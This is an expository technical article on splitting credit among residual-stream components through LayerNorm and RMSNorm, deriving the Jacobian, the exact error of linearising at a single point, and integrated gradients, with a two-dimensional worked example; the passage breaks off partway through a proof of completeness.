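# Integrated gradients through LayerNorm and RMSNorm, and the error of linearising at a single point

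## Normalisation layers and the problem of dividing credit

Integrated gradients divides a change in a neural network's output among the inputs or internal parts that caused it. It averages the derivative, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in an input, along a path from a chosen starting point to the input of interest. Researchers use it, and several related methods that need less computation, to find which words of a prompt or which parts of a model led to a prediction. These methods all have difficulty with the transformer, the architecture of most language models. A transformer repeatedly divides its internal vectors by a measure of their own size, usually with LayerNorm or RMSNorm, and there is no obvious way to split the result of such a division into shares. The approach that needs the least computation takes the derivative at one point and treats the layer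 as linear. This works very well for tiny changes, but the changes inside a real model are often larger.

### The residual stream and its components

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token position through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding, which is the vector the model looks up for the token, and the outputs of all previous layers. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

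*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the update for one layer, in the common "pre-normalisation" arrangement, as two steps:

x_mid = x + Attention(N(x))

x_new = x_mid + MLP(N(x_mid))

N is the normalisation layer. It sits on the side branch, so the stream itself runs on undivided while each block receives a normalised copy. Typically one more normalisation layer stands at the very end, just before the model converts the final vector into logits, the scores for each possible next token. Unrolling the updates gives the stream at any depth as a plain sum,

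x = c₀ + c₁ + … + c_K,

in which c₀ is the embedding and every other term is the output of one attention or MLP block. These terms are the components. (An attention block's output is itself a sum over its parallel heads, so a finer split is available to anyone who wants it.)

Attributing an output to components means assigning each component a share of it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes this as token attribution applied to the model's internal parts instead of the words of the prompt. The simplest method is direct logit attribution, which takes the inner product of each component with the logit's direction in the stream. Because the inner product of a sum is the sum of the inner products, the shares add up to the logit, provided that nothing nonlinear comes between the stream and the logits. The last normalisation layer comes between them and is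 nonlinear. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) therefore introduces its additive split with the words "Ignoring layer normalization". Elhage and colleagues also set the layer aside, because it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", but that scaling is what makes the credit hard to divide.

The nonlinearity of a normalisation layer is separate from the one described in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note. The note points out that the residual stream is linear only in the contributions actually made to it. Adding a vector halfway up the stack changes the outputs of all later blocks, so the effect higher up is not simply the added vector. This is correct, and it limits what one can conclude from the additive form. The problem at a single normalisation layer is narrower, because it takes the components that arrive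 there as given and concerns only how the layer passes them on.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to make training faster and more stable. For a vector x with d coordinates it computes their mean μ and their variance σ², subtracts the one and divides by the root of the other:

μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ,  σ² = (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²

LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ

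Training sets a gain γ and a bias β for each coordinate, and both are constant afterwards. The small number ε prevents division by zero. Without it, the formula would fail only for a vector whose coordinates are all equal, as Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues observe in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2026). The main formula of 2016 omits ε, but it is standard in later statements. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), for example, suggests 10⁻⁶.

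RMSNorm drops the mean. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that LayerNorm owed its success to the rescaling and that the centring was dispensable. Their version divides by the root mean square of the coordinates:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √((1/d) Σ xⱼ² + ε)

The RMSNorm paper's formula also omits ε. In the paper's experiments, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent, depending on the model. RMSNorm also drops the learned bias, which *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists as a difference alongside the missing mean subtraction. Llama 2 and Llama 3 use RMSNorm, while GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia use LayerNorm.

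The two layers are closer than the formulas suggest. Subtracting the mean from every coordinate is the same as multiplying x by the fixed matrix P = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is the vector of ones. Geometrically, as Gupta and colleagues explain, P removes the part of x that lies along that vector of ones. And σ is just the root mean square of what remains. So, with the same gain and the same ε,

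LayerNorm(x) = RMSNorm(Px) + β.

For x = (4, 2, 0), the mean is 2 and the centred vector is (2, 0, −2). The standard deviation σ of x and the root mean square of the centred vector both equal √(8/3), about 1.633. With unit gain and no bias, applying LayerNorm to x therefore gives the same result as centring x and then applying RMSNorm, which is (1.225, 0, −1.225).

Centring does not complicate the division of credit because it is linear. Applying P to a sum of components gives the same result as applying P to each component and adding the results. The gain is also linear, since it multiplies each coordinate by a constant. The bias belongs to no component and cancels when one output is subtracted from another. The only nonlinear step in either layer is dividing a vector by its own size, so one analysis of that step covers both.

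The centring may not do much. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the stream and the vector of ones before normalisation. The angle averaged about 90 degrees in both RMSNorm models and in four of the five LayerNorm models (the exception was GPT-2 XL), so in those six models there was, on average, almost no mean to subtract.

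If ε is negligible, the output before gain and bias always has length √d. It therefore lies on a sphere, and for LayerNorm on the part of that sphere where the coordinates sum to zero, as Chun (2026) describes in *The Geometric Cost of Normalization*. The layer keeps the direction of its input and discards the length, so doubling every coordinate of (4, 2, 0) leaves the output unchanged.

### Why the shares do not add up

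With the stream written as a sum, the division looks harmless at first: each component over a common divisor. But the divisor is itself a function of all the components. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, expand it for LayerNorm as

σ² + ε = Σ var(cₖ) + 2 Σ cov(cⱼ, cₖ) + ε,

where the second sum runs over pairs of different components, and the variances and covariances are taken across the coordinates of the vectors. A component that points the same way as the rest of the stream raises the divisor by more than its own variance. One that points against the rest can lower it. Either way a component does two things at once: it adds its own vector to the numerator, and it rescales everything that the other components put there.

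A two-dimensional example shows this. Let n(x) = x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x. This is RMSNorm with unit gain, ε = 0 and the constant factor √d left out. The residual stream starts at (1, 0). An attention block adds (0, 1) and an MLP block adds (1, 0), so the stream ends at (2, 1). We treat both additions as given vectors.

| Stream | Length | Output n(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
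| Start + attention: (1, 1) | 1.414 | (0.707, 0.707) |
| Start + MLP: (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) |
| Start + both: (2, 1) | 2.236 | (0.894, 0.447) |

The output moves from (1, 0) to (0.894, 0.447), a change of (−0.106, 0.447). Adding only the MLP vector does not change the output, because it lengthens the stream without changing its direction. Adding only the attention vector changes the output by (−0.293, 0.707), so the two separate effects do not sum to the actual change. Adding the MLP vector after attention changes the output by (0.187, −0.260), which lowers the second coordinate even though the MLP vector's own second coordinate is zero.

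Normalisation can account for much of a model's computation. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 very small transformers, of 4,051 parameters each, on sequences in which a cause determines the probabilities of two visible effects. After one effect, a model should assign a higher probability to one value of the cause. After a second effect that agrees with the first, the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds for that value against the other) should double. They found that the residual stream, after attention, encoded which value the evidence favoured but not how much evidence there was. The final LayerNorm produced most of the increase in log-odds, because the stream was smaller after two agreeing effects than after one and the layer therefore divided by a smaller number.

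They also tested the models on combinations withheld from training, where the stream shrank only 67 per cent as much and the log-odds fell short of the correct value. In the expansion above, the shortfall came from the covariances, because the components had their usual magnitudes but lined up differently with one another. An attribution based only on numerators would have missed this. They caution that their results do not transfer directly to large models, though the algebra of the divisor is the same at any size.

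Batch normalisation, an older relative, shows what it would take to avoid the problem. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, normalise each coordinate by its mean and variance over a batch of training examples. Once training is over, they replace these with fixed estimates E and Var for the whole training population, and the layer becomes

y = [γ/√(Var + ε)] · x + [β − γE/√(Var + ε)].

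Both brackets are constants, so the map is affine, meaning linear apart from a constant shift. For an affine map f(x) = Wx + b, the change between any two points is W times the difference between them. Each component's share is W times that component, the shares sum to the change, and a linear approximation is exact at any distance. If the divisor in the running example were fixed at 2, attention would contribute (0, 0.5) and the MLP (0.5, 0) in either order. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) classify batch normalisation after training as affine, and LayerNorm as not even locally affine because of its division.

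LayerNorm computes its statistics from the vector it is normalising, both in training and at inference. Ba and colleagues chose this design so that the layer would not depend on batch size and would suit sequences of varying length, but it also makes attribution awkward.

### Value and change

The question of how much a component contributed can mean two things, and the answers differ. The first is how much of the output's value, (0.894, 0.447), comes from each component. Dividing each piece of the stream by the final length, 2.236, gives (0.447, 0) from the start, (0, 0.447) from attention and (0.447, 0) from the MLP. These sum to the output exactly. Chen and colleagues compute their shares of a logit this way, holding the divisor at its observed value (a frozen denominator).

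The other question is what moved the output from (1, 0) to (0.894, 0.447). The value shares are a poor guide to this change. They credit the MLP with +0.447 in the first coordinate and attention with nothing, yet that coordinate fell by 0.106. The starting vector's contribution to that coordinate shrank from 1 to 0.447 as the divisor grew. The two blocks caused this loss of 0.553, but the value split attributes it to neither.

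In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) found the same discrepancy in video classifiers, whose final normalisation layer has no bias. Projecting contributions onto the classifier's weights for a class decomposes the logit's value exactly, but it also gives credit to a video token that only lengthens the residual stream vector, which does not change the logit. Over the range of logits they observed, the logit did not respond to 32 to 44 per cent of the classifier's direction.

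A decomposition of value can mislead about causes in another way. Chen and colleagues traced which components fed certain attention heads in GPT-2 small, on prompts that set a name-completion task and on matched controls that did not. Components in layers 2 to 6 that earlier intervention experiments had tied to the task appeared in the traces 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the controls. The frequency of first-layer components hardly changed. These components received high credit on every prompt, much like a constant bias, so they explain little of the difference between prompts.

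Measuring a change requires a baseline, or starting point, which is (1, 0) in the running example. It also requires derivatives. For a function of one number, the derivative is a slope. A normalisation layer takes d numbers and returns d numbers, so it has d² slopes, one for each pairing of an output with an input. The Jacobian is the matrix of these slopes. Multiplying it by a small step in the input gives very nearly the resulting step in the output.

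After training, the Jacobian of batch normalisation is the same at every point, but the Jacobian of n depends on the point. A nudge of 0.01 in the second coordinate moves the second output by about 0.01 at (1, 0), but by only about 0.005 at (2, 0), because the stream is twice as long there. Using derivatives to divide the change (−0.106, 0.447) between attention and the MLP therefore requires choosing the point or points at which to take them.

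## The derivative of a normalisation layer and the error of using it once

The Jacobian of a normalisation layer has a short formula. It shows how the derivative varies from point to point, and it leads to an exact expression for the error of estimating a large change from the derivative at a single point.

### The formula for RMSNorm and LayerNorm

Take RMSNorm with unit gain and ε = 0. Write r = ‖x‖/√d for the root mean square of the coordinates, so that the i-th output is yᵢ = xᵢ/r. A small increase in the coordinate xⱼ acts on the outputs in two ways. It raises the numerator of the matching output yⱼ, and it changes the divisor of every output, because r changes at the rate xⱼ/(dr). The quotient rule combines the two effects:

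∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = δᵢⱼ/r − xᵢxⱼ/(d r³),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) writes out the Jacobian entry by entry in this way. Since r² = ‖x‖²/d, the entries fit together into one matrix:

J(x) = (√d/‖x‖)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

Here x̂ = x/‖x‖ is the unit vector in the direction of x. Multiplying a vector by x̂x̂ᵀ gives its component along x, so I − x̂x̂ᵀ removes that component and keeps the part perpendicular to x. A matrix that does this is a projection, so *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) describes the Jacobian as a scaled projection. When the residual stream x changes by a small step, the layer removes the step's component along x and multiplies the rest by √d/‖x‖.

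The running example uses n(x) = x/‖x‖, so its Jacobian has no factor of √d. At the start (1, 0), the Jacobian has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). At the endpoint (2, 1), where the length is √5, its rows are (0.089, −0.179) and (−0.179, 0.358).

A positive ε changes the formula only slightly. With ρ = √(‖x‖²/d + ε) as the divisor,

J(x) = (1/ρ)(I − xxᵀ/(dρ²)).

The subtracted matrix is now slightly smaller than a full projection, so a small fraction of the component along x remains. A learned gain multiplies each row of the Jacobian by its own constant.

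The LayerNorm version follows from the identity LayerNorm(x) = RMSNorm(Px) + β, in which P subtracts the mean. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of LayerNorm is the Jacobian of RMSNorm at the centred vector Px, multiplied by P. With unit gain and x_c = Px, this is

J(x) = (1/σ)(P − x_c x_cᵀ/(dσ²)),

where σ now includes ε under the root. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) gives it in this form. *KiteNorm* (2026) starts from first principles, leaving out ε: it differentiates the mean subtraction and the standard deviation separately and then combines them. Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, factor the same matrix into a scale, a projection and the centring. LayerNorm thus removes two directions from a small step where RMSNorm removes one, because adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect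 either.

We can check the formula on the vector (4, 2, 0), whose standard deviation is 1.633. According to the formula, raising the middle coordinate by 0.1 changes the output by (−0.020, 0.041, −0.020). Recomputing LayerNorm for (4, 2.1, 0) gives a change of (−0.021, 0.041, −0.020), so the derivative is nearly exact for a step this small.

### Sensitivity falls as the stream grows

Because the Jacobian contains the factor 1/‖x‖, doubling the length of the stream vector x halves the effect of the same small step on the layer's output. The same scaling holds for any function that depends only on direction. If n(cx) = n(x) for every positive number c, then differentiating both sides with respect to x gives c·J(cx) = J(x).

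For LayerNorm, the size of the centred vector sets the scale of the derivative. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) illustrates this with three inputs. Without ε, the derivative at (10, 20, 30) is a tenth of that at (1, 2, 3), although the outputs are identical. The vector (100, 100, 100) is long but has no spread, so only ε keeps the derivative finite there. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* shows that, before the gain is applied, the layer can magnify a small step by at most 1/√ε, or 1,000 when ε is 10⁻⁶.

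The effect could be large in the same experiments on looped transformers, which apply one block repeatedly. When the state and the input injected at each iteration both shrank until a token's coordinates had a spread of only 0.004, the block could magnify a small disturbance about 980 times. Disturbances grew by up to 147 times over the next eight iterations, although every disturbed run in the paper eventually returned to its original fixed point.

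Tokens with unusually small vectors occur in ordinary language models too. In *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)*, Patil, Dennis and colleagues (2026) carried an error signal backwards through RMSNorm layers to train late layers with fewer resources. OLMo-2-7B has an RMSNorm after each MLP. In layer 27, the vectors entering it had an average root mean square of 0.886 in a small test batch, but the lowest value was 0.084. Dividing by such small numbers amplified the signal up to 12 times on outlier tokens, notably the one that marks the beginning of a sequence, which destabilised training. Patil and colleagues therefore set a minimum of 0.5 for the divisor in the derivative. In attribution, a derivative taken where the vector is short will exaggerate the effect of adding a large component, because adding it lengthens the vector and so increases the divisor.

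The scaling can also damp disturbances. *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out that if an earlier block has scaled up the stream, the next normalisation layer shrinks any disturbance in it by the same factor.

### Input times gradient vanishes

The projection removes everything along x, including x itself, so J(x)x = 0, as expected for a layer that discards length.

This matters because a common attribution method, input times gradient, multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. For a linear map y = Wx this is sensible, since the products add up to the output. For a normalisation layer they add up to zero. At the endpoint of the running example, the Jacobian turns the three vectors in the stream into these shares:

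- starting vector (1, 0): (0.089, −0.179)
- attention (0, 1): (−0.179, 0.358)
- MLP (1, 0): (0.089, −0.179)

The shares sum to (0, 0), while the output is (0.894, 0.447). Each share correctly describes the effect of lengthening its vector by a tiny fraction. But lengthening all three by the same fraction only lengthens the stream, so the effects cancel.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much survives when ε is positive. They added up input times gradient over the coordinates that enter a LayerNorm and compared the total with the same sum at its output. The two totals differ by the factor

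1 − Var/(ε + Var) = ε/(ε + Var),

where Var is the variance of the input. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, about one millionth of the total attribution gets through. Ali and colleagues call this relevance collapse. They conclude that the gradient of a transformer describes it only locally and is an unreliable guide to contributions, and they remedy the collapse by treating the divisor as a constant.

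Individual shares can be nonzero even though their total is zero. The projection also changes most gradients only slightly, since it removes one direction out of hundreds or thousands. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) tested this on feature vectors, which are directions in the stream that a model uses for a particular task, such as choosing between "she" and "he". They computed each vector once by differentiating through LayerNorm and once by leaving LayerNorm out. The lowest cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.998, an angle of less than four degrees. They also proved that, for a random direction in d dimensions, the expected angle is below 2·arccos(√(1 − 1/(d − 1))), which is under two degrees at a width of 4,096. Everett likewise found that the projection reduces the rank of a network's Jacobian (the number of independent directions it passes on) by a negligible amount.

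These results show that differentiating through the layer barely changes the direction of a typical gradient. We can infer little from them about a component that lies along the stream, as the MLP vector largely does in the running example, because the projection removes most of such a component. Dunefsky and Cohan's comparison also leaves out the length of the gradient, which they note depends on the length of the input. The gradient's length is the source of much of the error when a change is large.

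### Jacobian-vector products and their cost

At a width of 4,096, the Jacobian of one normalisation layer has nearly 17 million entries. Nobody needs to write them down, because attribution only requires the product of the matrix with particular vectors. For RMSNorm with unit gain and ε = 0, the product with a direction v is

J(x)v = (√d/‖x‖)(v − x̂(x̂·v)).

Computing this takes one inner product, one subtraction and one rescaling, so the work grows in proportion to d instead of d². The result is a Jacobian-vector product (JVP), which gives the rate at which each output changes as the input moves in the direction v.

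In a whole network, the same idea takes two forms. Forward-mode differentiation starts with a direction at the input and carries it through the network alongside the ordinary computation, multiplying it by each layer's Jacobian in turn. One pass gives the effect of that direction on all outputs. Reverse-mode differentiation, which is used to train neural networks, starts with one output, or one weighted sum of outputs, and works backwards through the layers. This produces a vector-Jacobian product (VJP), which gives the derivative of that single quantity with respect to all inputs at once. Either pass takes a small constant multiple of the computation in an ordinary run. The reverse pass also has to store intermediate results from the forward run, which takes a lot of memory.

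Which form takes less computation depends on the question. A model with 32 layers has 65 components at its final normalisation layer: the embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs. Finding each component's share of one logit takes a single reverse pass and 65 inner products, one per component. To find how each component moves the entire output vector, a researcher needs 65 forward-mode products. In the running example, a reverse pass from the second output coordinate at the endpoint gives the vector (−0.179, 0.358). Its inner product with the attention vector (0, 1) is 0.358 and with the MLP vector (1, 0) is −0.179. These values match the second coordinates of the shares above.

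Patil and colleagues give the reverse product for RMSNorm in closed form, with the gain γ and ε included. If g is the derivative of the chosen quantity with respect to the layer's output, and h is g with each coordinate multiplied by its gain, then the derivative with respect to the layer's input is

(1/ρ)(h − x(x·h)/(dρ²)).

They apply it directly to stored vectors, without the automatic differentiation software that a full backward pass would need.

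Some software supports the reverse form better than the forward one, but two reverse passes can replace a forward pass. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use this "double-backward" construction to push directions through most of a language model. They take the inner product of the output with an arbitrary vector u′, differentiate it with respect to the input, and then differentiate the result with respect to u′. This takes a constant number of passes for each direction, whereas the full Jacobian would take one pass for each coordinate of the stream. They had to switch off the usual fast implementation of attention because it does not support second derivatives.

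### The exact error of a single derivative

Single-point linearisation uses the derivative to estimate a change of any size. For a change from a start a to an endpoint b, it takes the Jacobian at some point p and estimates

f(b) − f(a) ≈ J(p)(b − a).

The usual choice for p is the endpoint, because the model's forward pass has already computed everything there. Multiplying the Jacobian by each component of b − a gives that component's share of the estimate. The shares always add up to the estimate, but the estimate may not equal the actual change.

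Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the problem in *DeltaTrace* using tangents and secants. A derivative is the slope of a tangent, which touches the curve at one point. The actual change corresponds to the slope of a secant, the line through the start and the endpoint. Their method attributes a language model's response to the words of its context by comparing a run on the original prompt with a run with those words masked. They observe that derivatives from the original run generally cannot reconstruct a change this large.

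For n(x) = x/‖x‖, the size of the mismatch at the endpoint has an exact formula. Let θ be the angle between a and b, and let t = ‖a‖/‖b‖ be the ratio of their lengths. Because J(b)b = 0, the estimate reduces to

J(b)(b − a) = −J(b)a.

Now split a into a part along b and a part at right angles to it. If b̂ is the unit vector along b, and ê is the unit vector at right angles to it on the side where a lies, then a = ‖a‖(cos θ · b̂ + sin θ · ê). The Jacobian removes the part along b̂ and divides the other part by ‖b‖, so

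estimated change = −t sin θ · ê.

The actual change is the difference between two unit vectors:

actual change = (1 − cos θ) · b̂ − sin θ · ê.

Subtracting the estimate from the actual change leaves an error with two parts at right angles to each other, (1 − cos θ) · b̂ and −(1 − t) sin θ · ê. Its squared length is therefore

squared error = (1 − cos θ)² + sin²θ (1 − t)².

The first term comes from the change in the stream's direction. As the stream turns, the output moves along a circular arc, while the estimate follows a tangent line and so misses the curvature. This term would be present even if the stream's length stayed constant.

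The term with (1 − t)² comes from the change in length. The estimate moves the output sideways in the right direction but by t times the right amount, because it applies the sensitivity at the endpoint to the whole path. If the stream doubles in length, t is one half and the estimated sideways movement is half the true amount, while if the stream shrinks, t is greater than 1 and the estimate is too large.

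The formula holds in any number of dimensions, since a and b lie in a common plane. It also covers RMSNorm with ε = 0, where the error and the actual change are both larger by a factor of √d. It covers LayerNorm too, if we measure θ and t on the centred vectors. A learned gain scales some coordinates of the error more than others.

Dividing by the squared length of the actual change, which is 2(1 − cos θ), gives the relative error in a simpler form:

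(relative error)² = sin²(θ/2) + cos²(θ/2) (1 − t)².

The table shows the relative error for several combinations of angle and length ratio.

| Angle θ | t = 0.5 (length doubles) | t = 0.9 | t = 1 (same length) | t = 2 (length halves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 51% | 13% | 9% | 100% |
| 30° | 55% | 28% | 26% | 100% |
| 60° | 66% | 51% | 50% | 100% |
| 90° | 79% | 71% | 71% | 100% |

The change of direction dominates when tan(θ/2) is greater than |1 − t|, and the change of length dominates when it is smaller. At 30 degrees the two are equal if the stream's starting length differs from its final length by about 27 per cent. When the length stays the same, the relative error is sin(θ/2). When the angle is tiny, the relative error is close to |1 − t|, so it can be large even if the output barely moves. For example, if a component doubles the stream's length while hardly turning it, the output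 changes only slightly, and the endpoint derivative accounts for only half of that change.

Derivatives become accurate when the whole step in the stream is small, because θ then approaches 0 and t approaches 1. If both additions in the running example are shrunk to a tenth of their size, the stream ends at (1.1, 0.1) and the relative error at the endpoint falls to about 10 per cent. At a hundredth of the original size, the error is about 1 per cent. In pre-normalisation transformers, however, the stream tends to grow with depth, as Everett describes for untrained networks. A baseline taken from an early layer will then often be much shorter than the endpoint, which makes t small and the estimate too low. How far the stream turns and stretches in practice has to be measured, as Trędowicz and colleagues did for video classifiers.

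### Three points in the running example

The running example has cos θ = 0.894, sin θ = 0.447 and t = 0.447. The squared error at the endpoint is therefore 0.011 + 0.061 = 0.072, and the error is 0.269. The actual change, (−0.106, 0.447), has length 0.460, so the relative error is 59 per cent. The change of length accounts for about 85 per cent of the squared error.

The start and the midpoint of the line between start and endpoint are the obvious alternatives, and they give quite different answers:

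| Where the derivative is taken | Attention's share | MLP's share | Estimated change | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 122% |
| Midpoint (1.5, 0.5) | (−0.190, 0.569) | (0.063, −0.190) | (−0.126, 0.379) | 15% |
| Endpoint (2, 1) | (−0.179, 0.358) | (0.089, −0.179) | (−0.089, 0.179) | 59% |

The estimate from the start is worse than predicting no change, which would give an error of exactly 100 per cent. Its formula is the same as for the endpoint, with 1/t in place of t. The stream is 2.24 times shorter at the start than at the endpoint, so the derivative overstates the sideways movement by that factor. The derivative also assigns nothing to the MLP, because the MLP's vector points exactly along the stream at (1, 0), and so it misses the MLP's effect once attention has turned the stream.

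The endpoint derivative picks up the MLP's effect, and both shares have plausible signs. But its estimate is 15 per cent too small for the first output coordinate and 60 per cent too small for the second. The error in attributing a single logit therefore depends on how that logit weights the output coordinates, and could be much smaller or larger than the error for the whole vector.

The midpoint works best here because the sensitivity there lies between the two extremes. For two vectors of equal length, its relative error is 1/cos(θ/2) − 1, or about 4 per cent at 30 degrees and 15 per cent at 60 degrees, compared with 26 and 50 per cent for the endpoint. Beyond about 114 degrees the midpoint does worse than the endpoint, because the straight line between the vectors passes closer to the origin as the angle widens, and the derivative becomes very large there. Using the midpoint also requires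 an extra evaluation at a point that did not occur when the model ran.

Liang and colleagues use the secant slope instead of the tangent for a function of one number. When a quantity is a product of two changing factors, they divide the joint effect equally between the factors. Applying these rules to n(x), written as x multiplied by 1/‖x‖, gives attention (−0.207, 0.655) and the MLP (0.102, −0.207). These shares add up exactly to the actual change. They depend on dividing joint effects equally, which is a reasonable convention but not the only possible one. They also require values from two runs of the model, whereas the endpoint derivative needs only one.

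### An underestimate in linear relation decoding

Research on how language models recall facts provides a measured case of derivatives that are too small. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a linear formula could replace much of the computation by which a model gets from a subject to a related object, for example from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" for the relation "plays the instrument". They took the model's internal vector s for the subject at a middle layer and its final vector at the position where it predicts the object. Writing F for the model's computation from one to the other, they approximated it as

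F(s) ≈ βWs + b.

The matrix W is the average of the Jacobians of F at eight example subjects, and b is a constant vector computed from the same examples. An ordinary first-order approximation would have β = 1. They found that the changes it predicted were too small, so they multiplied W by a larger β.

To measure the shortfall, they integrated the actual derivative along a straight line from one subject's vector to another's, which recovers the true change, and divided the result by the change that W predicted. For the four relations they reported, the average ratio ranged from 2.5 (which sport a professional athlete plays) to 4.3 (the birthplace that a name suggests). For GPT-J they chose β = 2.25, which raised average faithfulness across 47 relations from 0.43 to 0.59. Faithfulness is the proportion of subjects for which the linear formula and the model give the same top prediction. Larger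 values of β gave no further improvement, and at β = 5 faithfulness was down to 0.52.

Hernandez and colleagues connect the problem with layer normalisation. The model normalises s before using it and normalises the final vector before predicting a token, so changes of scale do not pass through. A derivative may therefore have the right direction but the wrong magnitude. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and their function F also covers many layers of nonlinear attention and MLP blocks.

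A single normalisation layer acting on vectors of similar length could hardly explain the measured ratios. For a Jacobian taken at one of the two subjects, the ratio would be 1/(t cos²(θ/2)), so two vectors of the same length would have to be more than 100 degrees apart to produce a ratio of 2.5. Averaging over other subjects should make the shortfall smaller still, because when all the vectors have the same length, the Jacobian at a third subject misses only the part of the change that lies along that subject's own vector. Normalisation could still explain the measured ratios if lengths varied widely or if the effect built up over many layers.

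Later work has focused less on magnitude. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) dropped the constant b and used only the product of the average Jacobian and the subject's vector. For relations between word forms, this worked nearly as well as the full formula in GPT-J and Llama-7b.

Rohweder and colleagues kept the constant β, choosing it for each relation from values between 0.5 and 5, but they explain its benefit differently. They rewrite the formula as the average of F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ) over the example subjects sᵢ. The terms F(sᵢ) don't depend on the subject s. With β = 1 this shared part dominates, and the formula returns much the same object for every subject. A larger β gives more weight to the part that depends on s. This is compatible with the earlier explanation, since a derivative that is too small would leave the shared part too dominant. But it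 makes better predictions with a larger β weaker evidence about the size of the derivative than the direct measurement along the line.

Rohweder and colleagues also built a readout that leaves out the shared part. β has no effect on this readout, because the final normalisation removes any overall scale before the model ranks the possible tokens. An error in magnitude does not affect this ranking, but it matters when a researcher wants the shares of several components to add up to a known change.

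A better scale does not make every relation linear. Rohweder and colleagues chose the best β and layer for each relation on the newer model OLMo-3-7B. The formula then matched the model's answer for 87.5 per cent of countries when the relation was the capital city, but for only 7.5 per cent of people when it was their father's name. None of the three papers held the normalisation divisors fixed and measured the shortfall again, which would show how much of it normalisation causes.

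## Averaging the derivative along a path

In the running example, the derivative at the start overstates the change in output and the derivative at the endpoint understates it. Averaging the derivative over all the points between the two removes the error. Hernandez and colleagues used such an average to recover the full change between two subjects. Integrated gradients uses the same kind of average and also divides the change into shares.

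### The definition for inputs and for components

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method for a network with a single output, such as an image classifier's score for one class. If F is the network, x the input and x′ the baseline, the share of the i-th input coordinate is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average derivative along this line, and the factor in front of it is the distance the coordinate moved.

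"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" shows why an average is needed with a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative at the input is zero, so using it alone attributes none of the change in f to x. The average derivative between the baseline and the input is ½, because the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2, gives the correct change of 1.

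A normalisation layer has a vector as its output, and the contributions of interest come from whole vectors instead of single coordinates. Let x₀ be the stream at the baseline, v₁, …, v_K the components added to it, and δ their sum. The path is x(α) = x₀ + αδ, and a component v receives

share of v = ∫₀¹ J(x(α)) v dα,

which has one entry for each output coordinate. This is still the 2017 formula, applied to a different set of inputs. Imagine a dial s_k for each component that scales it from 0 to 1. The output f(x₀ + s₁v₁ + … + s_Kv_K) is then a function of K dials, and its derivative with respect to s_k is J v_k. Integrated gradients turns all the dials up together, so results about inputs carry over to components.

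Because v stays the same along the path, its share is v multiplied by the average Jacobian. The shares of several components therefore add up to the share of their sum. For example, an attention block receives the same total whether a researcher treats it as one component or as 32 separate heads.

Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) use this integral in *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*. They start from the stream as it enters a transformer block and compute one share for the block's attention output and another for its MLP output, both carried through the normalisation layer that follows. Features built from these shares are among the inputs to a small network that flags likely hallucinations.

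### Why the shares add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus in four steps.

1. Follow one output coordinate along the path. Let h(α) = fᵢ(x(α)), so that h(0) is its value at the baseline and h(1) its value at the endpoint.
2. The point x(α) moves with constant velocity δ. By the chain rule, h′(α) is the i-th entry of J(x(α))δ.
3. By the fundamental theorem, h(1) − h(0) is the integral of h′(α) from 0 to 1. Doing this for every coordinate gives f(x₀ + δ) − f(x₀) = ∫₀¹ J(x(α))δ dα.
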